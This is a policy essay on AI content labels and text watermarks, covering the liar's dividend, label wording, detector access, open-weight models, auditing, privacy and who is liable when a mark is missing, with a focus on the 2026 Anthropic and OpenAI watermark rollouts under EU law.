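Politicians can exploit doubts about AI by calling a genuine recording a deepfake. The advantage they gain is known as the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested false claims of misinformation in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who made these claims about a written report of a scandal gained more support than those who apologised or didn't respond. The claims were less successful against video, according to Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*.

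Video may now offer less protection against false claims that real footage is fake than it did in the American experiments, which took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politicians who lied at about 4.2 out of 7 for leadership, compared with 3.0 for those who apologised.

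But this experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so part of the gap may exist because admitting fault hurt the politician. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap.

These studies show that lying about a recording can work, but they don't show that labels make the lie more effective, and the evidence for that is weaker. In the bribery experiment, the general warning made people less willing to judge the official guilty based on a real video, even though it didn't convince them that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. In their later experiment, where a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, a false specific warning had no significant effect.

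### Wording, placement and hidden marks

A label can describe how content was made or warn that it may mislead. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined AI origin with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The German study found no difference between "AI-generated" and "misleading", but the explanation under both labels mentioned AI, so the comparison didn't fully separate the two kinds of label.

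A warning that content is misleading is harder to apply than a neutral "AI-generated" label. A platform can add the neutral label automatically when it finds a watermark, but someone has to check the claim before adding the warning. A sensible policy would use the neutral label widely and reserve the warning for content that a fact-checker has examined.

Neutral wording can still cause offence. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that Meta had wrongly applied it to their pictures. The vaguer label is less likely to be wrong, but it gives viewers less information.

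Placement matters because people can't respond to a label they don't see. Wittenberg and colleagues put their label in a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone for at least five seconds before the video. Few platforms are likely to interrupt people for that long, so such warnings may have less effect in everyday use.

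All these experiments tested notices that people could see. A hidden watermark can't change a reader's mind unless software finds it and displays a notice. Uuk quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who says that AI companies will have to work with platforms to make their marks visible.

### Does marking stigmatise people who need help with English?

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research centre, argues that text watermarks could penalise people who use AI to improve their English. She imagines an analyst who spends a week on research, builds the argument, checks the evidence, and then asks AI to make the prose sound natural. The model might choose every word, and an employer who found the watermark could conclude that the analyst hadn't written the report. This could affect many people, because speakers of English as an additional language outnumber native speakers by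 about four to one.

Evidence for the stigma includes a study by Rae, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, in which people felt more negatively towards content creators when they believed that AI was involved. Part of the reason may be that readers overestimate AI's role. In experiments by researchers at the University of Zurich, people distrusted headlines with an AI label even when a person had written them, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole article, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*. A label such as "language edited with AI" might therefore cause less distrust than "AI-generated".

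The main reply is that readers can't see a watermark as they would a public label. Uuk notes that readers can't distinguish Claude's watermarked text from unmarked text, and that the watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation. The analyst's readers normally wouldn't know the watermark was there.

This reply is weaker when an employer or university has a detector and knows whose work it is checking. Bologa accepts that universities have a problem with AI cheating, but a watermark doesn't show how much of an essay the model wrote. Institutions could reduce the harm by asking how a person used AI before drawing any conclusion from a watermark.

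The case for marking is stronger for fake recordings, as Bologa also accepts. A visible label on a fabricated video can correct a false belief about what happened. But a label on the analyst's report could damage the analyst's reputation without helping readers judge the argument.

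## Who should carry the responsibility: developers, deployers, platforms or governments?

No single party can do the whole job, so each should do the part it controls, and someone else should be able to check the result. Developers are best placed to mark content and test models, deployers to disclose what they use AI for, and platforms to show people the marks. Outside evaluators can check what developers claim. To compare these roles, it helps to ask who controls each step, who has the information, who can act most cheaply, and who the rules would not cover.

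### The case for each party

The case for relying on developers is that only they can act at the source. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that current AI watermarks require the cooperation of model providers. One change by a developer can cover millions of users at little cost, and only the developer can routinely test a model before release. The human rights group WITNESS wanted developers to go further and build marks into the models themselves. But developers often don't know who will read a message or why a customer is sending it. A rule for developers alone would also not cover people who run their own models.

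AI companies argue that deployers should carry the responsibility. In its customer guide *EU AI Act*, OpenAI tells customers that they are responsible for meeting their own legal obligations and must not use its services for banned manipulation. This position serves OpenAI's interests, but it has merit because a campaign chooses its audience and message and can easily add a disclosure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice revealing a chatbot's purpose and instructions halved the chatbot's effect on opinion. A campaign that deploys a chatbot writes those instructions, so it could provide such a notice. However, relying on deployers is weakest against campaigns that want to deceive voters, since they have the most reason to omit the notice.

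Platforms control what viewers see. OpenAI argues that provenance works only if it survives after content leaves the platform where it was created. Platforms can also limit how far content spreads. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that Snap stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed and that Substack, a newsletter service, added an after-the-fact detector. But a platform can't do anything about a chatbot's private text messages, and it can't check for a watermark if the developer won't share the detector.

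Camera makers and publishers could authenticate real content instead. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, hopes that a missing credential will eventually be a warning sign. This approach doesn't require deceptive people to cooperate, and broadcasters already have reasons to protect their reputations. However, the burden falls on honest people, and a bystander whose old phone can't sign footage gets no protection. A signature also can't show whether a chatbot's argument is fair.

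Governments and independent evaluators can run tests without having a product to sell. In *AI Watermarking*, a study of 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue that independent assessment can be critical to ensuring that marking tools work and are secure, and that government action may be needed to bring it about. But evaluators can test only what a company or a law gives them access to. Governments also have political interests, since a ruling party might like to know which messages persuade voters. An evaluator of persuasion should therefore be independent of ministers as well as companies, and publish its methods.

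### Two ways to introduce a text watermark

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced text watermarks in 2026 to comply with the same EU law, but they made different choices about whom to cover. In the table, "API" means the interface other companies use to build a model into their own products.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by default | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex (its coding tool), in the EU |
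| API customers | Marked | Can switch the mark on for some models, in any country |
| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |
| Reason for the coverage | No durable way yet to limit the mark by region | Wants to learn from use and feedback |

Anthropic's worldwide marking may not be permanent. The company has no durable way to restrict the mark to one region, but it is still evaluating other approaches. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the mark off.

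According to Rijo, OpenAI says its regional launch gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". But text crosses borders, so a consultant in Washington could use ChatGPT to write an article for French voters that would have no watermark by default. Marking output in every region avoids this gap, but it also applies a European rule to people whose own governments have not adopted one.

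Letting API customers choose whether to watermark is easier to defend, because EU law puts the marking duty on whoever turns a model into a finished system. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that publishers who use the API can decide whether to turn watermarking on. The same option lets a company that sells fake product reviews leave it off.

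Anthropic's approach drew much more protest. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites business press reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions. A free tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 "stars", or endorsements, on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The watermark could also affect writers who never use Claude, because it can carry over into their documents when they quote Claude's text (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text*, 2026).

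### Why companies waited for a law

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it released one. Willison (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on two surveys OpenAI ran in April 2023. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users thought technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

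The surveys show a collective-action problem, in which companies might all accept a change that none wants to make alone. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each. If one adds a watermark and a tenth of its users switch to the other, it falls to 90 million while its rival grows to 110 million. If both add watermarks, those users can't avoid them by switching. Marking also mainly benefits teachers, readers and voters, who may not be the company's customers. The Decoder similarly noted that, unless the industry adopted a standard, a ChatGPT watermark could hurt OpenAI's business without solving the wider problem.

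The 30% figure probably overstates the loss of users, because people were predicting their own behaviour, and using ChatGPT less doesn't mean leaving it. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, before the EU required it, so fear of losing users did not stop every company.

A common rule removes much of the disadvantage of going first, but only where the rule applies. An American choosing between Claude and ChatGPT now faces almost the same choice as the one described in the survey, because Claude's text has a watermark and ChatGPT's has none by default. A worldwide rule would end that difference, but it wouldn't cover models that people run themselves.

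A common rule can't resolve OpenAI's other objections. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes OpenAI's 2024 statement that bad actors could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried that detection would do more harm to non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing tools. Willison concluded that watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage". A common rule deals with the competitive disadvantage but leaves much of the ineffectiveness.

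Marking can even make AI use less visible. According to Information Age, analysts at the research firm Gartner expect that the new rules may lead more workers to use AI systems their employers haven't approved.

### Who may use the detectors?

In August 2026, Anthropic promised to offer a detection service soon, and by late 2026 it was available only as a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who can apply, including regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use the service to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to expand access but gives no date. Anyone can already check files for Anthropic's Content Credentials.

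OpenAI keeps its text detector closed to the public, unlike its image and audio checker, because the detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Abu-Fadel thinks a newsroom that meets OpenAI's criteria could get access.

Restricted access to watermark detection gives institutions an advantage over the people they accuse. A university may be able to check a student's essay for Claude's watermark, while the student can't run the same test before or after handing in the essay. Both companies should at least let an accused person have someone other than the accuser check the result.

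The other reason for secrecy is that a public detector can help attackers. Someone who wants to remove a watermark could change a few words, run the detector again, and keep the changes that lower the score. A forger could do the reverse and make human-written text look like a model's work.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses two secret keys. The provider marks text with both, offers a public detector for one, and keeps the other private. A forger can use the public detector to imitate the first signal but gets no feedback on the second. In the researchers' tests, checking suspicious texts against both keys caught most of the forgeries that had fooled the public detector, even when the forger adapted to the defence. Access to the public detector made removing the watermark only slightly easier. These tests used open-weight models and the researchers'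 own watermarks, so a company would need to repeat them on its own system before making its detector public.

Even with two keys, the provider would have the final word in a dispute, which is awkward if the dispute is about whether its own model wrote a libel. *DHMark* (2026) describes a possible remedy called PVMark, in which the provider uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran its private detector correctly without revealing the key. Publishing everything needed for detection could be worse, because if the same information lets people create the watermark, finding one no longer proves where a text came from.

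### What can open-weight developers, hosts and users do?

Text watermarks usually work in the sampler, so anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs their own sampler can leave the watermark out without needing an attack to remove it.

Control over sampling can affect a watermark's reliability even when the model stays on a company's servers. Anthropic warns that the watermark for six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings for how randomly the model chooses words. Users of an open-weight model control those settings and all the other software that runs it.

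**Developers** can train a watermark into a model's weights. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) sorts watermarking methods by when they apply, from before training to the final choice of each word. A watermark learned in training doesn't depend on the software a user runs to choose each word, although further training may weaken it. None of the methods the study compared met all four of the AI Act's criteria (reliable, interoperable, effective and robust). It would therefore be unreasonable to require open-weight developers to guarantee a permanent watermark, but the law could require them to supply watermarking software that is on by default, since many people never change a default.

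Since developers can't recall released weights, they also have a stronger duty to test for persuasion first, including with the safeguards removed.

**Hosts** either offer only the weights for download or run the model on their own servers and send customers the results. Those that run the model control the sampler, so they can add a watermark as easily as OpenAI can. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google released a free version of its text watermark that works with software from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Download sites have less control, but they can refuse to list image generators that lack marks, as California will require them to do from 2027.

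Laws need to distinguish between developers, deployers and platforms. Fábrega and colleagues use "model provider" for anyone who develops a model or gives others access to it, either by answering their requests or handing over the weights. The term is useful for research, but a law that gave every model provider the same duty to mark text would require some of them to mark text they never handle.

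**Users** who run a model themselves are the hardest group to regulate. A regulator can make a registered political party label its deepfakes, whichever model it used, because the party has an address and a reputation, but an anonymous troll has neither. Some of the policy documents in the study by Fábrega and colleagues call for a ban on removing watermarks. Such a ban should apply only to people who remove a mark in order to deceive, because anyone who thoroughly rewrites a chatbot's draft also removes its watermark, perhaps without knowing it was there, and researchers have to remove watermarks to test them.

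Even together, these duties would not cover a determined deceiver using a downloaded model. The remaining defences against that person's content are the platforms, after-the-fact detection, and the authentication of real recordings.

### Who checks the developers?

A developer that tests its own model for persuasion chooses the prompts, the comparison group and the pass mark, and then decides what to publish. Google's trial of Gemini 3 Pro shows why this is a problem. The trial was too small, but its result was reassuring, and a company that gets a reassuring result has little reason to pay for a bigger trial. This doesn't suggest that Google acted in bad faith.

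Outside testers have already filled some gaps. FAR.AI found that Gemini 3 Pro would argue for extreme harms, and the trials against champion debaters measured several companies' models against the same standard.

Outside testers usually get a model after its release, with its safeguards on. They need earlier access and a version without safeguards to find out what an abuser could do. They should also be free to choose their own prompts and publish without the developer's approval. If the developer pays them directly, they may worry about losing the next contract, so a common fund supported by all the large developers would be better. Outside testing is practical, since the EU's AI Office already has the power to evaluate models itself and Google included independent external testing in its report on Gemini 4 Argon.

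Watermarks need outside checks too. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims about Anthropic's watermark by what it would take to settle them. Outsiders could fully check only one of the company's assurances, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and it held up. To learn more about the general method, the researchers tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. In prose, SynthID-Text had no more effect than changing the random numbers used to generate the text. In code, it reduced correctness by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. The detector did barely better than chance on code.

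Those results can't show how Claude's own watermark behaves, because its settings are private. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to disclose their settings and release matching outputs with and without the watermark. They also want accredited auditors and a shared test method. The matching outputs alone would settle much of the argument over quality, and a company could publish them without revealing its key.

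### Privacy, free expression and small firms

The main privacy fear is that a watermark could identify the user. Anthropic denies this, and the published method supports the denial, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key. It could then identify the source of a text by finding the matching key, without adding anything to the text. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this.

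Tracing people this way would be harder than it sounds. If a company tested an unmarked text against 1,000 customers' keys, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the text would match one key on average by chance. The company would need a stricter threshold and longer passages. Tracing would still be possible, so it is worth auditing how companies assign their keys.

A watermark shared by all of a company's users can also affect privacy. Suppose the police find an anonymous pamphlet criticising a mayor and a detector links it to Claude. The result doesn't name the author, but the police would know which company to ask for records. Since law enforcement is on Anthropic's list of eligible users, companies should demand a proper legal order before handing over any conversation and publish how often the police use the detector.

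The free-expression objection is that governments shouldn't force people to attach a message to what they write. This objection is stronger against visible labels than against hidden marks, which don't change what readers see or stop anyone from publishing. But writers may still avoid a tool if they fear an employer will find its mark in their work. The narrowest rules, such as a duty to label realistic fake recordings of politicians, are the easiest to justify.

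Small firms should be able to mark content fairly cheaply. Google's text watermark is free, and Rijo reports that OpenAI plans to release its own as open-source software. A firm that builds on OpenAI's image tools gets marked pictures without extra work. Running a reliable detector for years is a bigger burden, but a shared detection service would spread the cost.

Comparing two models in a persuasion trial would cost the £78,000 estimated earlier, which is more than the €60,000 maximum fine that a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face for failing to mark its content. It makes sense to require such trials only from the developers of the most powerful models, and to let small firms rely on the developers' results unless they retrain the model to be more persuasive.

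Definitions can also impose duties on people who aren't running a business. AB 3211, a California bill that failed, defined a provider as any organisation or individual that creates or "substantially modifies" a generative AI system and makes it public, even for free. A student who retrained an image generator and shared it online could have counted as a provider.

### When a mark is missing or wrong

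Blame for a missing watermark is hard to assign because the provider, a customer or a later editor could be responsible, or the passage may have been too short. Usually only the provider can investigate, and it has no reason to find itself at fault. Regulators should therefore require providers to prove that their systems mark content reliably in general, rather than expect an injured person to prove what happened to one article.

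If a detector's result leads to a false accusation, the provider should be responsible for the error rates it publishes, and the institution that punishes someone should be responsible for that decision. Institutions currently lack the information to decide well. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found that no company with a deployed text watermark had published how it calibrated its detector. The next month, OpenAI gave a target false positive rate of 1%, but a university would still need to know the rate on its own students' essays.

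Sharing responsibility can leave nobody accountable. Suppose a software company uses OpenAI's API to build a tool that writes articles for European political campaigns. The company never switches on the watermark because it assumes OpenAI already has. A campaign uses the tool to produce an article falsely claiming that its opponent closed a hospital, and publishes it without a label. The article then spreads on a social network.

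When the opponent complains, the software company blames OpenAI's default setting. OpenAI points out that its customers are responsible for their own compliance. The campaign says the article needed no label because an editor reviewed it. The social network says it only distributed what the campaign wrote.

EU law required the software company to mark the text, and the campaign to label it unless someone had properly reviewed it. But the opponent can't prove that either of them failed to do so, because the detector is closed to the public and the Code of Practice doesn't require a record of each review. A fine from a regulator wouldn't compensate the opponent.

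Small changes would make it much easier to find out who failed. OpenAI could turn the watermark on by default for API customers that serve the EU, and state in every response whether the text is watermarked. The campaign could keep a dated note of who reviewed the article and what they checked. The opponent could then ask an independent body to run the detector and inspect the note.
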